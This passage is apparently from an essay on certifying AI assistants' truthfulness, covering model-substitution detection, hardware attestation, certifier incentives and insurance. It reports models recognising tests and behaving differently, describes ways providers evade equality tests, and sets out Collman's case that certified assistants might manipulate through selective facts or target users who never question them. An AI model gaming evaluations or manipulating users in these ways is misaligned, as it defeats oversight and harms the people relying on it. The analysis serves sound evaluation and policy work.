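A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A certificate based only on tests therefore covers only behaviour under test, and the certifier needs evidence from real conversations before extending it to ordinary use. Test awareness is itself difficult to measure. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model, notes that the company found more explicit signs of test awareness than in recent models, while one of its measurements suggested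 the opposite.

Current evidence would support a certificate that gave the system's version, the date, the types of question and the results. It might list a falsehood rate below 1 in 1,000 on insurance questions, four severe falsehoods found in 500 hours of adversarial search, and 290 self-corrections in 300 cases where testers questioned the system's mistakes. An insurer could use those figures to compare products and decide which answers its staff should check.

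The evidence does not support a promise that a system will never lie, or even that it will never lie to defend a mistake. The narrower promise is easier to test, and the best recent MASK scores suggest that developers can get closer to it than they could in early 2025. But a model that lies in 5% of pressured examples still falls short, and a certifier who found no such lies would have shown only that they were rare in the situations tested.

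## Proving that the system in use is the one certified

A certificate describes one version of a system in one configuration. A patient who opens an insurer's chat window sees only text, and the system behind it may have changed since the certifier tested it. Evans and colleagues point out that the developer might also have given the certifier a different system from the one it later released.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an "open-weight" model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Meta advertised Maverick's second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that it mentioned in its announcement but did not release. Users noticed that the leaderboard model wrote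 long answers full of emojis, while the one they had downloaded did not. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its rules. The released version then came 32nd. LMArena measures what people like, not what is true, but a truthfulness certificate would be just as misleading if one product name could cover two models.

### What a certificate has to name

A model with the same weights can also become less truthful when its instructions or infrastructure change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on X, ran with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that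 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

A certificate for an insurer's assistant would therefore have to cover at least these parts:

| Part of the service | A change that could cause falsehoods | What the certificate should record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | New training makes the assistant guess more often | A hash of the weights |
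| Precision and serving software | The company rounds the weights to save memory | The precision and software versions |
| Instructions | The insurer tells the assistant to discourage claims | A hash of the instructions, or limits on what the insurer may add |
| Documents | Last year's policy replaces the current one | Permitted sources and how often the insurer must update them |
| Tools | The assistant can no longer look up a patient's cover | The tools and their versions |
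| Answer settings | The company shortens the time for reasoning | The permitted settings |
| Routing | A cheaper model answers at busy times | Every model that may answer |

The certifier can't freeze everything, because an insurer, for example, may add policies every week. The certificate would have to cover any document of a specified kind from a specified source, and the certifier would have to test the assistant on a good range of such documents.

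A hash works well when users can download the model, because they can compute the hash themselves and compare it with the certified one. It is less useful for a remote service. Meta, for example, could have given LMArena the hash of the released weights while a different model answered the voters' questions.

### Comparing answers from outside

The easiest check needs no cooperation from the company. A tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the certified model, then looks for differences. Since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the tester has to compare how often different answers occur.

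*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. It counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same word, or piece of a word, in the same position. If answers from the same source match each other noticeably more than they match answers from the other source, the models are judged to differ. With about ten answers to each of 20–25 prompts, the test typically detected altered models 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

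A company can defeat this test by switching models only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed a Llama model's answers with those of a quantised copy, which has less precise weights. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the certified model. Asking the system what it is doesn't help much, since hidden instructions can make it give another model's name.

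Honest companies also complicate the comparison, because they choose different settings and rarely document them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for these differences. It calculates how unlikely each answer would be if the certified model had written it, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely. This works because an unusual setting tends to shift every answer a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers that the certified one would hardly ever write.

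The test used 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. The company also adapted Gao and colleagues' test and a newer one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Neither adapted test detected any of the 10% substitutions.

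*API-TAIL* reports its worst result from an experiment in which the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. The test never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. This result should concern certifiers most, because a developer that quietly ran a close relative of its certified model might escape notice.

Substitution seems common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which claim to sell access to leading companies' models, including in countries where those companies don't offer it. Of 24 services from three resellers, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their patterns of answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical questions through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers, whose customers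 could not have relied on a certificate for the real Gemini. Zhang and colleagues warn that such tests provide evidence of substitution, not proof, and that a service that passes may change later.

Testers can watch for later changes with a 2025 method from Chauvin's team, which sends the single letter "x" every hour and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. This costs about $0.14 a year for each service. Over more than four months, the team found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. The companies confirmed none of them. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply. Only 23% of the services the team could reach disclosed the probabilities this method needs.

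The team's 2026 method needs only the text the model produces. It finds prompts for which the model gives two next words almost equal probability, so that a tiny change in the weights makes one of them dominate. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Daily checks over 23 days found changes in 8 of 53 services. In one case, the company's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters.

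New computer chips can also set off these alarms, so an alarm doesn't show that a system has become less truthful. A similar benchmark score doesn't show that it is still as truthful, either. Cai and colleagues found that quantising a large Llama model lowered its score on a general-knowledge test only from 78.17% to 77.84%, but that drop of 0.33 percentage points is more than three times a permitted falsehood rate of 1 in 1,000. An alarm should therefore lead to a new truthfulness test before anyone imposes a penalty.

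Outsiders usually have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare with the system in use. A certifier with full access before release could keep a copy, or store thousands of the model's answers to secret prompts.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation gives the user a signed report of what a remote computer is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. Nvidia's recent AI chips include this technology. A check could work like this:

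1. The certifier publishes hashes of the approved weights, software and instructions.
2. When the service starts, the protected hardware computes hashes of what it has loaded.
3. The user's device sends a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains this number, the hashes and the key for the encrypted connection.
4. The user's device checks the signature through the manufacturer and compares the hashes with the certifier's list.

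The random number prevents the company from reusing an old report. Including the connection key prevents it from presenting one machine's report while another machine answers.

The protection doesn't slow the service much. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected service produced 2.9% less text per second. With one request at a time, it produced about 15% less.

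Users must still trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the software. Cai and colleagues note that the serving software must be open source for outsiders to know what its hash represents. The approved program must also be unable to load unapproved instructions after the check, or the company could change the assistant without changing any hash.

The certifier is checking the owner of the computer, who can tamper with the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from up-to-date server processors. These included keys for signing attestation reports, which would let a dishonest company forge the reports. Evans and colleagues suggest running the system on a trusted third party's hardware, which would make tampering harder but require the developer to hand over its model.

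### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof can show which weights produced an answer without relying on trusted hardware. In the usual arrangement, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the company publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a hash, and sends a proof with each answer. Anyone can then verify that the committed weights produced that answer from the given input, without seeing the weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier checks the commitment against the announced model, which is the step that matters most to a certifier.

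Full proofs are still very slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The system took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it. At that rate, one proof for each of a million conversations a year would keep about 12 machines busy all the time, and leading models are far larger.

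The same paper proposes a lighter method that verifies only the values along a path through the network. It takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to the whole computation and 12 milliseconds to verify the proof, but checking part of the computation gives weaker assurance than proving all of it. *NanoZK* proves each layer of the model separately, so many machines can work at once. This shortens the wait, though the work still has to be done. The ZK-DeepSeek system in the 2025 paper is meant to support a model with 671 billion parameters, but a commercial service would also need the proofs to be fast and affordable.

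Proving only a random sample of answers would reduce the computing time. The company could commit to each answer as it sends it, before knowing which ones the certifier will ask it to prove. If a substitute model had written 5% of the answers, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 0.6% chance of missing them all. At 388 seconds each, the 100 proofs would take about 11 hours.

A proof must also cover the instructions and documents the model received. A model with certified weights can still give a false denial if it is working from last year's policy, and the proof that those weights produced the answer will still be valid.

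### Audits, registers and revocation

Evans and colleagues also describe a fallback that needs no special technology. Auditors would occasionally inspect developers, and a developer that had deployed an uncertified system would face severe consequences, including losing its certificate. If a developer used an uncertified system on 10% of days, 12 surprise inspections a year would have about a 72% chance of catching it.

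The certifier would keep a public register, and companies would sign their systems' statements so that users could tell who had deployed them. A user, or preferably the user's software, would then check four things:

- The company deployed this system.
- The company claims that the system has a certificate.
- A well-known certifier has certified one of the company's systems.
- No certifier has ever revoked one of the company's certificates.

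Meta could have passed equivalent checks in the Llama 4 case, because it had released Maverick, it advertised a ranking, LMArena had ranked one of its models, and it had no earlier revocation. The register therefore needs to list exact versions and configurations, so that users can look up the version named in a signed answer. A company could still name the wrong version, but if an auditor later discovers the substitution, every mislabelled answer is evidence against the company.

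The fourth check also treats an honest mistake like a fraud, which gives companies a reason to hide faults. A register could record why each certificate ended. It could also issue certificates that expire after a week unless the certifier renews them, so that a revoked certificate would lapse within a week even if a user's software missed the announcement. An assistant that has a million conversations a year would have about 19,000 in that week.

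### When an update needs a new test

New weights should normally require a full test, even if the developer says the update affects only one subject. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code and could detect the change even in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. For new instructions or tools, the certifier could test the affected tasks and a smaller sample of other tasks. Routine changes to hardware or serving software might need only a comparison of answers before and after the change, followed by a truthfulness test if the answers differed.

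Repeating full tests with thousands of answers after every update would be expensive for a product like GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI updated after 22 days. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a system it classes as high-risk undergoes a "substantial modification", but not for changes that the provider planned and the first assessment covered. A truthfulness certificate could likewise list permitted changes in advance.

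Small updates can still add up to a large change. If each one raised the falsehood rate by 10%, a certifier who compared each version only with the one before might approve them all, yet after ten updates the rate would be 2.6 times as high. The certifier should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test. Urgent corrections need an exception, because making a developer wait would keep the faulty version in use. The register could list the corrected version as provisional, with a deadline for testing it.

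### Models that other people modify

Unmodified open-weight models are among the easiest to check, because anyone can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with those from a service that claims to run the same model. But 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin's team suspected in 2025 affected open-weight models, so publishing the weights doesn't ensure that companies serve them unaltered.

Modified copies are the hardest case. Anyone with suitable hardware can train a downloaded model further, perhaps to improve its medical knowledge or to make it promote a product. The new weights have a new hash, so the original certificate no longer applies, and the original test results may not either. The developer cannot recall the copies or even find out how many exist, and a certifier could not test them all.

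Responsibility could pass to whoever makes the change. Under the AI Act, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties. This rule is reasonable for a company that sells a modified assistant, but hard to enforce against someone who publishes one anonymously. Evans and colleagues suggest "walled gardens", such as app stores that admit only systems meeting a truthfulness standard. A store could refuse any version missing from the register. People could still run untruthful copies elsewhere, but it would be harder to pass one off as the certified original.

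## When a certificate deserves belief

A buyer can use a public register to check that an assistant is the version a certifier passed, but passing may be weak evidence that the assistant is truthful. Untruthful developers want a certificate at least as much as truthful ones do. Buyers therefore need to know how hard it is for an untruthful system to pass, and whether the certifier has a reason to be lenient.

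### What makes a signal credible

George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) explains how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose companies would pay $1,000 a month for a truthful assistant and $400 for an untruthful one, but can't tell them apart. If 30% of assistants are truthful, a company will pay at most the average value, (0.3 × $1,000) + (0.7 × $400) = $580. A developer who spends $700 a month keeping an assistant truthful loses money and stops selling it. Once buyers realise that only untruthful assistants remain, the price falls to $400.

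Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains how a degree can be reliable evidence of ability even if it taught nothing useful. Employers can't observe ability directly, but able people find it easier to finish a degree. If finishing is hard enough for everyone else that the higher wage isn't worth it to them, only able people will do it.

A certificate likewise informs buyers only if untruthful systems find it harder or costlier to get. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Seeing a certificate should raise a buyer's trust only if

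P(certified, given truthful) > P(certified, given untruthful)

Suppose a certifier passes 95% of truthful systems and 20% of untruthful ones, and 30% of applicants are truthful. Of 1,000 applicants, 285 truthful systems and 140 untruthful ones pass. The probability that a certified system is truthful is therefore 285 ÷ 425, or 0.67. That is more than double the 0.30 for all applicants, but about a third of certified systems are still untruthful.

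An application fee can make certificates more reliable without any change to the test. If a certificate is worth 100 to any developer, applying is worth 95 on average to a developer with a truthful system and 20 to a developer with an untruthful one. A non-refundable fee between 20 and 95 deters the developer with the untruthful system and still leaves the other better off for applying. If developers know whether their systems are truthful, every system that passes will then be truthful.

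The fee also has to apply to each attempt. At a fee of 10, an untruthful developer who can retake the test needs five attempts on average, so it spends 50 to gain 100. If all developers keep trying until they pass, 30% of certified systems will be truthful, the same as among applicants, and buyers will learn nothing from the certificate. At any fee above 20, the five attempts cost more than the certificate is worth.

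This scheme's weak point is its assumption that a certificate is worth the same to every developer. An insurer whose assistant falsely denies expensive claims may gain far more from patients' trust than an honest competitor. If the certificate is worth 500 to the untruthful developer, a 20% chance of getting it is worth 100, and any fee high enough to deter that developer also deters the truthful one. With these pass rates, a fee can deter only the untruthful developer if the certificate is worth less than 4.75 times as much to it as to the truthful one (0.95 ÷ 0.20). A fee of 20 would also exclude a small truthful developer with so few customers that a certificate is worth only 15 to it. A better test helps with both problems. If only 2% of untruthful systems passed, a fee just above 10 would deter even the developer who stood to gain 500.

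### When the wrong developers apply

Evans and colleagues consider leaving certification optional. Even a good test can then produce a misleading certificate. Suppose there are 20,000 developers, of whom 6,000 are truthful. Only 300 of the truthful developers apply, because most already have a good reputation, while 7,000 of the 14,000 untruthful ones do. With the same pass rates, 285 truthful and 1,400 untruthful systems get certificates. Only 17% of certified systems are then truthful, compared with 31% of uncertified ones, so a sensible buyer would avoid certified systems.

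Something like this seems to have happened with TRUSTe, an American company that awarded privacy seals to websites. Edelman compared its member list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each website a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs on offer to check for spyware. He did the same for BBBOnLine, a rival seal that examined applicants more closely. His sample was about half a million of the most popular sites.

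| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference persisted when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The better result for BBBOnLine depends on three untrustworthy sites and could be due to chance.

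SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, which didn't restrict how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could follow every rule and still count as untrustworthy. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that ordinary users take a seal as a sign of general good conduct. This is a fair reason to judge the seal by what users cared about, but his figures don't show how many certified sites broke TRUSTe's privacy rules.

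TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion and called its process rigorous. It said that on average 12% of applicants did not earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Those changes may have done some good, but the 12% failure rate doesn't show that the seal was informative, because good and bad applicants could have failed equally often. A certifier that wants people to believe its certificates should publish the share of known untruthful systems that its test catches. It can measure this by deliberately putting such systems through the test.

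Edelman describes how TRUSTe's procedures could let bad sites pass. The company charged up to $7,999 a year but relied heavily on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had reportedly revoked only two seals in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

Buyers should eventually learn to ignore a useless seal. Edelman suggests that this takes a long time when a certifier starts with reputable members and users are slow to notice that later members are less trustworthy. He traced TRUSTe's old member lists and found that none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. He had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. A truthfulness certifier whose first clients are the most careful developers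 could gain users' trust in the same way, and keep it for some time after it began certifying less careful ones.

In November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, brought a case against the web privacy firm TRUSTe, alleging that it had promised to recheck its members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe had also let members describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) quotes the FTC as saying, "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers". The final order, announced in March 2015, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or giving others wording that misrepresents it (FTC, 2015).

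TRUSTe paid $200,000, according to The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014). That is less than $200 for each missed check, and TRUSTe could charge a single member thousands of dollars a year. A truthfulness certifier would be even more tempted to skip checks, because it might have to test a product again after every update.

### When the assessed company pays

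TRUSTe earned fees from the websites it certified, so stricter standards would have cost it money in the short run. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies are also normally paid by the organisations they assess. A certifier can resist the pressure to approve its clients if its reputation is worth more than any one client's business, but it may not if it needs the next contract.

From 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when this arrangement changes in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

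The rules already contained sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their licences every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 to carry out properly, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

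The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
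| Repeat measurements | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats |

The median repeat visit came ten days after the auditor's. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reports with measured pollution in both groups.

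Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system, whose income no longer depended on the plant, were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. The improvement also appeared when Duflo and colleagues compared the same audit firms' work under both systems, so more honest auditors joining the new system can't fully explain it.

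The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a measure of how much pollution normally varies. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because plants received them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. A higher fee alone might only give the auditor more to share with the plant, and random assignment would help little if the fee were too low to pay for measurements. They also found some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that the accuracy payments improved reporting further.

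A truthfulness certifier could work under similar rules. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign a certifier at random and pay it a fixed fee, and another group would regrade a random fifth of the answers. Suppose the certifier hid 20 falsehoods to let a failing system pass. The chance that the regrading would miss all of them is 0.8^20, or about 1%.

Truthfulness is harder to remeasure than pollution, though. Graders have no shared instrument and may honestly disagree about a claim, so a bonus for agreeing with the rechecker could teach certifiers to copy the rechecker's misconceptions. Some of the repeated answers should therefore be ones for which experts have already established a verdict from documents. Random assignment also requires several competent certifiers with no stake in the developer, and there may be very few for the largest AI systems. Duflo and colleagues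 warn against assuming that their results apply in other sectors. Still, their experiment is direct evidence that changing how auditors are paid can make them more truthful, and no one has such evidence for rules that only tell auditors to be independent.

### What existing and proposed schemes check

Most AI assessment schemes let companies choose their own assessors, as Gujarat's old system did, and few check whether an AI system's statements are true.

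| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the assessor | Who oversees the assessor | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | The developer would choose, and presumably pay | The state's attorney general | No specific test |
| California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | Normally the audited company | A state agency, through registration and complaints | No test |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | No outside assessor; the provider assesses itself | Not applicable; national authorities can inspect the product | Accuracy at the system's task |
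| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | The provider | National authorities | Accuracy at the system's task |
| AIUC-1, for AI agents | The company seeking the certificate | The company that owns the standard | Outside tests for hallucinations |

SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. The original bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. Each organisation would have proposed its own methods, including how it would audit developers and stay independent of the industry. The attorney general could have revoked an organisation's designation if it lost its independence.

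The legal defence gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. If the defence is worth 10 million dollars to a developer, a small difference in strictness between two certifiers matters far more than any difference in their fees. The attorney general would have to notice that a certifier had become lenient, and might do so only after a certified system had done damage. The bill listed "malign persuasion" among the risks to address, which comes closer to covering deception than most AI laws do, but it did not require a certifier to measure how often a system states falsehoods.

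AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state, given the public a way to report their misconduct, and restricted their other dealings with the companies they audited. A register helps buyers find out whether anyone has complained about an auditor. But Gujarat's auditors were also licensed, and licensing did not stop them from filing false reports while the plants paid for the audits.

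The EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Accuracy here means doing the assigned task well, so a system that ranks job applicants could meet the requirement without making a statement in words. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for health insurance, but an assistant that only answers patients' questions about their cover would probably fall outside it.

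For most uses on that list, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems need approval from an outside organisation called a notified body. National authorities appoint these bodies and check that they are independent, but the provider still chooses one and pays it. The notified body can examine the technical documents, the training and testing data and, when other checks are not enough, the trained model itself. Its certificate lasts up to four years. The EU has postponed these high-risk duties, so they did not yet apply in late 2026.

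The AIUC-1 standard comes closest to checking truthfulness. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, published it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It covers subjects including security, privacy and reliability, and requires companies to take steps against hallucinations and have outsiders test for them at least every three months. That is frequent for a certification, though some models change sooner. The certified company chooses and pays an approved auditor. The standard doesn't appear to set a maximum rate of falsehoods, so two certified agents could differ greatly in how often they mislead customers.

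BSI, the British standards body, tests chatbots for factual correctness, but its trust mark covers only risk management. A patient who saw the mark on an insurer's website could easily think it meant the chatbot's answers had passed a test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, early 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that would tell readers how thoroughly a company building the most advanced systems had been audited. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems with limited access, and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Higher levels give them more access to the company's records and staff. At the highest, they verify continuously and try to rule out deception by the company. The proposal concerns safety and security, but a truthfulness certificate could use the same idea. Buyers should know how much access the certifier had,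 because "falsehood rate below 1 in 1,000, from tests through the public interface" is a weaker claim than the same rate from a certifier who has seen the training data and real conversations.

### Insurance and guarantees

An application fee costs truthful and untruthful developers the same, but a deposit that developers lose if their certified system proves untruthful costs truthful developers less on average. In the earlier example, a certificate is worth 100. Suppose each developer must also put down a deposit of 250, and later checks expose half of the untruthful systems that passed and wrongly condemn 2% of the truthful ones. An untruthful developer that gets a certificate can then expect to lose 125, more than the certificate is worth, so it has no reason to apply even if the test is free, while a truthful one can expect to lose only 5.

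Certifiers could promise to compensate people who relied on a bad certificate. Akerlof suggested guarantees as a remedy for hidden quality. Edelman found that the online seals offered no such guarantee. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications at all, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability. Edelman doubts that certifiers will volunteer to take on such costs, and suggests making them liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Less drastically, regulators could publish complaints about certified companies, as the American government does for airlines.

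Insurance puts a third party's money behind the claim that an assistant is truthful. Suppose an assistant holds 100,000 conversations a year and one falsehood in ten leads to a payout of $800. If it states a falsehood in 0.1% of conversations, the insurer can expect to pay $8,000 a year. At 2%, the insurer can expect to pay $160,000. An insurer that misjudges the rate loses its own money, so it has a reason to test carefully and to charge about 20 times as much for the higher rate. Buyers could learn something from the price without understanding the tests.

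But the price reflects only the falsehoods that lead to claims. If the second assistant's falsehoods were so convincing that only one in 100 led to a claim, the expected cost would fall from $160,000 to $16,000. A false denial of cover that a patient never questions costs the AI system's insurer nothing. Cheap insurance is therefore good evidence that a system makes few careless mistakes that customers discover, but only weak evidence that it doesn't skilfully deceive them.

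An insurance policy's value as evidence also depends on when it pays out. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover for chatbot errors through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Its policy pays out when a system becomes much less accurate than it was in its initial assessment, for example when its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Having the policy therefore suggests that a system's performance will stay stable, but an assistant that has been wrong 15% of the time from the start could have the same policy and never trigger it.

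The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links the two approaches by arranging insurance for agents certified under AIUC-1. Insurers that lose money whenever certified agents perform badly will want the standard to be strict. This is an advantage over TRUSTe, which lost nothing in the short run when a certified site misbehaved. The arrangement works only if the policies cover large enough losses and the company's income doesn't depend mainly on the number of certificates issued. In late 2025, however, some large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they could not yet price the risk.

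### Penalties for false accuracy claims

A developer can also advertise an accuracy rate without having it certified. The claim is useful evidence only if a false one is likely to cost the developer more than it earns.

Texas probably brought the first case about an advertised hallucination rate. At least four major Texas hospitals used an AI product from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, to summarise patients' conditions. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced a settlement over allegations that this figure and others were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that if it advertised such figures in future, it would either explain how it defined and calculated them or have an independent auditor support them.

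To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe hallucination, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Buyers should have asked for evidence for that reason alone. The rate also depends on what the company counts as "severe", so the duty to publish the definition is probably worth more than a small fine would have been.

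Workado, which sold software for recognising AI-written text, advertised its detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in its complaint that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss if half the texts were AI-written. The developers had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify academic writing, although Workado said it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts. A certificate for an insurer's assistant could mislead buyers in the same way if the certifier had tested the assistant only on general knowledge.

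The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The FTC says the order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

These duties help an honest developer, because a competitor can no longer beat its accuracy figures by making up better ones. But both cases ended with promises about future conduct. If a company expects only to have to withdraw a false claim years after winning the customers, it has little to lose by making one. Regulators could change that by taking the profits from sales based on the claim.

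### If manipulation takes other forms

Collman argues that even if a certificate reliably identifies systems that rarely state negligent falsehoods, it could leave users worse off. A system trained to sell or persuade may still have an incentive to mislead people after training has removed its false statements. It could instead use selective facts, emotional pressure, stories or suggestion. He compares this to a chess program that is forbidden to give checkmate with its queen but would still beat a weak opponent just as often in other ways.

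This alone would only make a certificate less useful than it seems, but Collman thinks it does damage when combined with greater trust. Users who see a certificate may relax their guard against a system that has moved to methods the certificate doesn't cover. Obvious lies at least teach people to be suspicious, and a certificate would remove that lesson. TRUSTe's users made the same kind of mistake if, as Edelman believes, they took a privacy seal to mean that a site would not send them junk mail.

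Whether the objection succeeds depends on how many misleading recommendations certification removes and how much more often users follow the rest. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 recommendations an assistant makes are misleading, 6 because they contain false statements and 4 for other reasons. If users follow half of all recommendations, the assistant misleads them into a bad decision 5 times in 100. After certification, the 6 false recommendations disappear and users follow 80% of those that remain, so the assistant misleads them about 3 times in 100.

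| Of the 6 false recommendations, how many return as misleading but true ones | Misleading recommendations per 100 | Bad decisions per 100 if users follow half | Bad decisions per 100 if users follow 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| All 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The certificate can harm users only if greater trust and displacement occur together. Users are then worse off than at the original rate of 5 in 100 once more than about 38% of the old deception returns in another form. The table leaves out the benefit users would get from following more of the good recommendations.

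Evans and colleagues would use follow-up questions to catch some of the manipulation that a rule about explicit statements would otherwise miss. If a user asks whether a sales pitch was misleading, and it was, the system must either admit it or state a falsehood that an adjudicator can punish.

Collman accepts that this would extend the standard's reach, especially if specialists asked the questions during certification. He also allows that only a few users might need to ask questions after release, provided the penalties were high enough. But he has doubts about systems that know their users well. An assistant with years of someone's messages might predict that this person never asks follow-up questions, and manipulate only users like them. A standard can't simply forbid such knowledge, because a well-meaning assistant needs it to avoid misleading that person by accident.

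He presents his conclusion as a possibility that nobody has ruled out. He recommends making a certificate's limits vivid to users, since a warning in the small print would be much less effective. Ideally, users would experience harmless examples of manipulation that a certified system can still carry out.

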